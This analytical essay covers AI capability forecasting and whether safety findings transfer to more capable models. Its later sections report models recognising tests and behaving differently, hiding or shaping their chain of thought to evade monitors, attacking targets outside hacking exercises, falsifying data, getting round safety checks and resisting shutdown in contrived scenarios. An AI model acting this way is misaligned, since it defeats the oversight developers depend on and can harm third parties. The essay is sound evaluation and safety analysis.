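The technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees about the improvement in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He looks at the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. Someone who needs reliable work without supervision should probably give the 80 per cent measure more weight than the 50 per cent one.

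Both comparisons have a weakness that OpenAI itself mentions, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers may have given the agents different work as the agents improved. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers began to hand over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suited the agents.

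The kind of work also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single horizon for "research" doesn't show this difference, just as an average treatment effect doesn't show who benefits.

### A steadier index, and what it leaves out

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. Harder tests can measure further progress once models master the easier ones, so the index depends less on any single set of tasks. According to the Russian report, the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

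These two rates are close, but a study of Anthropic suggests that progress there has sped up more. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their findings. On Anthropic's own index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from the company's use of AI in its research, but was very unsure of this figure.

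Part of the difference comes from which models the analysts count. An earlier estimate of 1.7 times left out new models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and its pace did not otherwise change. Outsiders who fit a trend to public models may therefore learn of a change months after it begins.

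METR's estimate has problems too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. If METR is right, however, AI has changed the process that produces the trend, so the old trend may no longer hold, as Lucas warned about economic policy.

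Trends in particular fields can also change pace. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks how well models carry out cyberattacks in tests, and newer models have exceeded the earlier trend.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made a forecast in January 2026 and checked it seven weeks later. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

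Researchers also used data up to April 2026 to forecast time horizons on problems that models solve without writing out their reasoning. They expected these horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes the results of their test of Astra. Mowshowitz reports a third forecast, by Ryan Greenblatt, of how much AI progress would speed up in 2026.

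| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours (likely range 15 to 40) | About 12 hours by February, about a working week by November |
| Time horizon without written reasoning | 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 |
| Speed-up in AI progress during 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.9 times at Anthropic |

All three forecasts were too low, although the working week is at about the top of Cotra's range. One burst of progress could explain all three misses, so they are not independent. People may also be more likely to write about a forecast that missed badly. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of this selection by surveying a regular panel of experts. In 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

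Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well models will do on tests but overestimate how much they will help people in their work. In the trials with laboratory novices and experienced programmers, AI helped less than forecasters had expected. Raising every forecast to correct for the low test predictions would therefore make the predictions about people's work less accurate.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

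A smooth trend is less useful if particular abilities appear without warning. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some do. On certain tasks, small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better, so results from the small models did not predict the improvement.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if it gets all ten right. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

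| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Scoring single steps shows gradual improvement, while scoring whole answers shows almost none and then a rapid rise. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that the jump need not reflect a sudden change inside the model. But for someone worried about a dangerous task that requires all ten steps, the whole-answer score is the one that matters. Single-step scores give warning only if somebody has identified the steps and tested them separately.

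Later results support both sides. METR's overall curves are fairly smooth, but on a single task a model often either always succeeds or always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The average can rise steadily while a newer model goes from always failing to always succeeding at a particular task.

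Average performance can also jump. Astra's result without written reasoning covers a whole set of tasks, and it came years ahead of the forecast. The size of the jump is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, so its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

### What "the model cannot do it" means

A test score depends on both the model and its setup. An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and feeds the results back to it. When METR changed the software that runs its tests, it compared several models on the same tasks.

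| Model | Horizon with older software | Horizon with newer software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Chance could explain much of this, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the older software.

Other changes have larger effects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined records of what agents did during tests. Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures in some evaluations, and supplying a missing tool often improved performance by over 10 per cent. In one airline customer service test, faulty and ambiguous tasks caused the score for consistent success to understate the agents' ability by nearly 50 per cent. Scores can also be too high,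 because some agents found answers online or exploited mistakes in the scoring.

Test results also depend on the computing budget. Kirgis and colleagues cite hacking tests in which success kept rising as agents used more tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose success rises by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time with a million tokens would then succeed 40 per cent of the time with 100 million. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore underestimate how often a well-funded attacker would succeed with the same model.

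Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, recommend that evaluators specify the system's version, settings and tools, and how much computing power it could use. "Model X cannot do Y" then becomes a narrower claim, such as "this version of model X, with a web browser and a million tokens, failed at Y in all ten attempts". Even that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

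A genuine success is easier to interpret than a failure, because it shows that the model can do the task in at least one setup, just as a positive trial shows that a treatment can work somewhere. A failure might disappear when somebody writes a better scaffold for the same model.

### Trend or theory?

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state a theory of capability before they interpret any score. Most evaluators report a simple average, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which designers of school examinations use, instead estimates ability using how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Two models with the same number of correct answers can therefore receive different ability estimates. Cognitive diagnostic models list the separate skills that each question requires.

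The choice affects predictions too. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Seventy need only coding skill, and the other 30 also need good judgement. Successive models score 30, 50 and 70, so the trend predicts 90 for the next one. If the models have improved only at coding, the next one will still score 70. The earlier scores contain no sign of this, just as repeated trials in districts with good attendance can't show what tutoring does where attendance is poor.

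METR's results on new open-ended tasks suggest that this concern is realistic. METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason for the gap is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

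People who plan by trends can reply that claims about what AI lacks have often been wrong. Karnofsky (2025) notes in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that models have matched people on image recognition, speech recognition and language understanding, and that events quickly refuted many claims about what only humans could do. He concludes that AI no longer has "stable, well-understood limitations" that policymakers can rely on. The theory that models will remain poor at judgement could also be refuted.

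For the next few months, a trend is probably the better basis for planning, if planners use several starting dates and allow for faster growth than any of them implies. METR's fastest trend line roughly predicted the performance of a model released ten months later, though nobody had a good theory of what that model would be able to do. Over several years, the trends diverge so much that planners need a reason to choose between them, such as a limit on computing or evidence that skill at coding carries over to judgement.

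Jo and Wilson's proposal doesn't yet give that reason, because their theories describe how to infer a model's abilities from its answers, not how those abilities will change when a developer trains the next model. They also say no theory is strictly better than the others. But an evaluator who followed their advice would at least report coding and judgement separately, which would show whether both were improving.

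## Do safety findings about today's models hold for more capable ones?

Developers can usually expect their next model to be better at coding than the last one, even if they can't say by how much, but they can't assume it will also be safer. A safety finding is about how a model behaves or whether a safeguard works on it, rather than what the model can do. A more capable model may behave better, worse or just differently.

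Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 tasks that it could finish sooner by switching off the software that monitors it, and the model never does. If the runs are independent, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the model would switch off the software in fewer than 0.3 per cent of runs on similar tasks. But to conclude that the next model will be as safe in real work, the developer needs further assumptions, because the result may have depended on conditions that the next model doesn't meet.

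| Condition | How a more capable model could fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| The model behaves in tests as it does in real work | It recognises tests and behaves differently in them |
| Its written reasoning shows how it decides | It decides more without writing anything down |
| It lacks the skill to do the harm | It acquires the skill |
| Its training covers the situations it meets | People give it new kinds of work and more access |

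Greater capability could remove any of these conditions, but it need not, so each one requires its own evidence.

### Recognising a test

Suppose two models each break a certain rule in 2 per cent of real tasks. They also break it in 2 per cent of the tests they mistake for real work, but never in tests they recognise as tests.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests recognised | 40% | 90% |
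| Rule broken in tests | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Rule broken in real work | 2% | 2% |

The newer model appears six times as safe, although its behaviour in real work is the same.

Test recognition rose between recent OpenAI models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo tested Astra in six artificial scenarios over three days. In 41.1 per cent of samples, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that, with so much test recognition and so little time for testing, low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

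OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, with another model simulating the software tools' responses. The output mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of tasks for Astra and 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both measurements count only recognition that appears in a model's written output, so the true rates could be higher.

To see whether Astra behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious violations than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer in the full set. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out the influence of recognition that neither model put into words.

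A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it correctly spotted some flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nothing was real, the exercise is weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. However, the Institute points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before going beyond their instructions.

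It is less clear that test recognition rises with capability in general. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) based its conclusion on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and left out the Qwen family, whose results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of 11 models, including Qwen models. In two of the three families, the signal did not rise steadily with size and sometimes fell. All these models are far less capable than Astra, which differs from its predecessors in training as well as ability, so neither study settles what the next large model will do.

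The way models recognise tests may change too. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) studied six small models and found that the smaller ones reacted to a prompt's format, while the larger ones often reasoned about its context. If this pattern continues, rewriting a test so that it no longer looks like one will work less well on more capable models, so the remedy, like the original finding, will depend on the model.

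### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other models to check this text for signs of bad behaviour. A finding that such a monitor catches most violations depends on the text reflecting how the model decides. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper calling this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

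Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and took this as a good sign for monitoring. Its test asks a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. The system card gives these scores for chains of thought of similar length:

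| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The original finding seems to have been correct for the models of the time, but it did not hold for Astra. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly train Astra on the content of its reasoning, and it doubts that changes in the model's design are responsible. The increase went together with Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning.

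OpenAI also measured directly how much a monitor could learn from Astra's chain of thought. A second model read it and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When Astra wrote at length, most of the gap closed, but a difference remained in two sets of tests. A monitor that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

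Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI told it to, though apparently only on tasks that needed little written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests of that kind, and that Astra followed safety restrictions more often than Sol overall. This is more reassuring about Astra's present behaviour than about monitoring. If a later model behaved badly, developers might have less chance of noticing.

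Whether this safeguard lasts also depends on what developers build. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which let a model do more of its processing without writing it out. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

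### Safe because it can't

Some reassuring results show only that a model failed at something dangerous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Black and colleagues tested the separate skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there, and found that the models of the time fell short. Phuong and colleagues found that models did badly on tests of situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances.

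Such findings are the most likely to become outdated, because capability trends apply to dangerous skills as well as useful ones. Recognising a test is part of situational awareness, so Astra's results suggest that the second finding may already be at least partly out of date.

Greater skill can also make a model safer. A more capable model may understand its instructions better, or complete a task properly where a weaker one might cheat. The second explanation doesn't account for one of Astra's best results. OpenAI chose very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none, even though Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3 per cent of the time.

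### Behaviour that improved

Astra did better than Sol in most of the behaviour tests in the system card.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past a safety check that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, with the usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
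| Serious violation in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

These figures are evidence against the idea that more capable models must behave worse. OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned them. But in the replayed coding tasks, Astra looked for passwords and similar credentials more often than Sol did.

Tests based on an older model's failures can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 10 per cent of situations, and the situations where one fails are unrelated to those where the other does. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would fail 100 per cent of the time and the new one 10 per cent, though neither is safer than the other. OpenAI designed the planted-target test after an incident with earlier models, and its fixed set of prompts for extracting harmful help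 were written to defeat earlier models. The replayed coding tasks are better evidence in this respect because they came from ordinary work.

The coding result has a different weakness. OpenAI identified violations by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less, so the monitor may have missed more of its violations. OpenAI counted 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53 per cent. If the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's violations but only 60 per cent of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 57, a fall of 38 per cent. The improvement would vanish only if the monitor caught Astra's violations at less than half the rate it caught Sol's. Astra therefore probably behaved better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

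Small changes in the setting can matter more than either weakness. In the Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet. When the instructions ruled this out more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure, about 9 to 15 per cent, accounts for chance but not for a change in wording. Settings also change after a model's release. Within four weeks of launching Astra, OpenAI was using it to power "dots", agents that run all the time.

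### No harm so far, and harm on demand

People sometimes argue that later models will probably be safe because present ones have done little damage. Others argue that later models will be dangerous because researchers have already made present ones lie or resist being shut down. Both arguments apply results from present models to later ones, so anyone making them needs a reason to think those results would have been different if later models were going to behave differently.

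Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that models a few years from now will resist correction by their developers. The table gives invented probabilities for three kinds of evidence from present models, and shows how likely she should think resistance is after seeing each one.

| Evidence from present models | Probability if later models will resist | Probability if they won't | New estimate |
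|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance in ordinary use | 95% | 99% | 19% |
| Resistance in a scenario designed to provoke it | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Resistance in ordinary use | 5% | 1% | 56% |

If present models seldom resist in ordinary use, that is weak evidence about whether later models will, because we would expect it either way. Russell's chicken would likewise have been fed every morning whether or not the farmer planned to kill it. Resistance in a scenario built to provoke it is also weak evidence, because such a scenario will often produce resistance whatever later models are like. Resistance that nobody set out to provoke would be much more informative.

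A contrived demonstration can still refute the claim that no model would ever take a particular harmful action. Lynch and colleagues, for example, tested 16 models in invented crises where a harmful act was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, and the models sometimes did it. But some reasoned about the company's interests rather than their own survival, so they may have been trying to solve the problem they were given. The researchers thought the artificial setup might understate how often models would do this in reality.

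Present models have now also done harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked a real website, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skill. Nobody had asked them to attack it, so the incident is closer to the last row of the table than a staged demonstration is, although it did not happen in ordinary use.

### How reviewers judge the evidence

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies relevant to loss of control, which they define as developers losing the ability to reliably predict or steer an AI system. The studies concern eight properties of AI systems that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on construct validity (whether it measures the property it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers all the important parts of that property)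 and external validity. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative. One with mostly cautious ratings made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, and one with mostly reasonable ratings made it highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on what the study found. The reviewers then combined the studies of each property.

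Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Self-replication was rated speculative because its two studies disagreed, and situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of harm. None of the 25 ratings for external validity was "reasonable"; some studies received more than one rating because they examined more than one property.

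The reviewers rated external validity by asking whether a study used a narrow set of models or tasks, had realistic conditions, and brought out what the models could do. They also asked whether the researchers' choices had shaped the result and whether the models' recognition of the test could have affected it. They did not ask whether a finding would hold for later models, so even a study with a perfect rating would show only what present models do in practice.

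The reviewers warn that later models that can plan and act might deceive people by withholding data, whereas today's studies mostly look for false statements in text. The newest models they covered date from mid-2025, and OpenAI alone has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The reviewers call their ratings a baseline for monitoring and not an upper limit on the risk.

The ratings also depend on how strict the reviewers are. More lenient scoring would make agency (the ability to pursue goals independently) and strategic deception highly plausible, while stricter scoring would make most of the properties speculative. Situational awareness would change direction. The reviewers also gave priority to influential studies, which tend to report striking results. They discuss Summerfield and colleagues' comparison of research on AI scheming with the ape language studies of the 1970s, in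 which researchers read too much human-like thinking into animals' behaviour.

The reviewers think that high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test could cause the harm it was meant to study. Toxicologists have the same difficulty with aflatoxin, but they can compare human liver tissue with that of rats. AI researchers can't make a similar comparison between today's models and ones that don't exist yet.

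### Learning from deployment

One response is to release models in steps and learn from each one how to make the next safer. OpenAI partly does this. It used Astra internally under restrictions before making it more widely available to staff, and it based its monitoring of outside customers on that experience. After the Hugging Face incident, it tightened the isolation of its tests and created the planted-target test. Some people go further and argue that because no catastrophe has happened, there is still time for safety research to mature.

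Uuk and colleagues reject that last argument. They say capabilities research receives far more money than safety research and moves faster, so safety research is unlikely to keep up unless somebody deliberately changes this. They support monitoring after release, but think it isn't enough for the worst incidents, because people might not detect them, trace their causes or recover from them.

Both sides have a point, because the answer depends on how often a failure happens and whether it can be undone. Astra's measured rate is about six serious violations per 10,000 coding tasks, which is often enough for a developer to find them and improve the next model. A failure that happens once in ten million tasks would almost certainly be missing from a sample of 54,218, and if it can't be undone, a developer can't wait for it to happen before learning how to prevent it.

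Learning from each model in turn also works better when the changes between models are small. Control over written reasoning rose from 16 per cent in Sol to 61 per cent in its immediate successor, Astra, so experience with one model can be a poor guide even to the next.

### Rules about retesting

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, companies must fully assess serious risks before putting a model on the market. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points throughout the model's life, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, the tools the model can use, or who has access to it.

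A rule for when to retest a model works only if dangerous changes keep pace with the measure that triggers retesting, and if the new tests check for those changes. Retesting after every doubling of computing power would not have revealed Astra's control over its reasoning unless the tests measured that control.

The Code also says that companies need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". This saves pointless work, but a company has to know which parts still apply without repeating them, which is the extrapolator's circle. The Code helps somewhat by requiring companies to review their safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to doubt it. Possible reasons include a change in how they develop models, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and a change in a model's abilities or tendencies.

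A developer can also leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches a dangerous level. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even for internal use of a model with Critical hacking ability, and the company strengthened its controls once it decided that Astra *might* reach that level. To set a margin, a developer needs to know roughly how fast the ability is growing. If it acts at half the dangerous level and the ability doubles every four months, it has four months to prepare, but if the next model triples the ability, that model will already be past the dangerous level.

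The Code tries to allow for this by having companies estimate when they will exceed the highest risk level that any of their models has reached. Annual reviews must also consider how the companies expect to develop models over the next 12 months. These rules rely on fairly accurate forecasts, but recent forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too low. In their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they wanted the chapter reviewed regularly, "such as every 2 years", with faster updates only in rare emergencies.

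### Relying on a "similarly safe" model

The Code lets companies rely more directly on an earlier result. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, companies must normally have independent experts evaluate a model unless it is already proven to be comparably safe or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The overview adds that companies need not publish summaries of their safety reports for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

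*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists comparable benchmark results among the criteria for calling a model "similarly safe". This criterion is reasonable for a small update that adds no new abilities, since a full outside evaluation would probably find little. But it assumes that the benchmarks measure everything that made the earlier model safe, so Cartwright's objection to judging by similarity also applies here.

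Published benchmark results are also hard to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 of them and found that 96.5 per cent of the measurements lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half of cases. A company can avoid this problem by running the same tests on both models itself, but outsiders then have to trust its choice of tests.

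Astra is much more capable than Sol, so it would be a poor candidate for the exemption, but comparing the two shows how much that choice matters. Astra looks safer than Sol on most tests of behaviour, but worse on test recognition and the readability of its reasoning, which affect how trustworthy those behaviour tests are.
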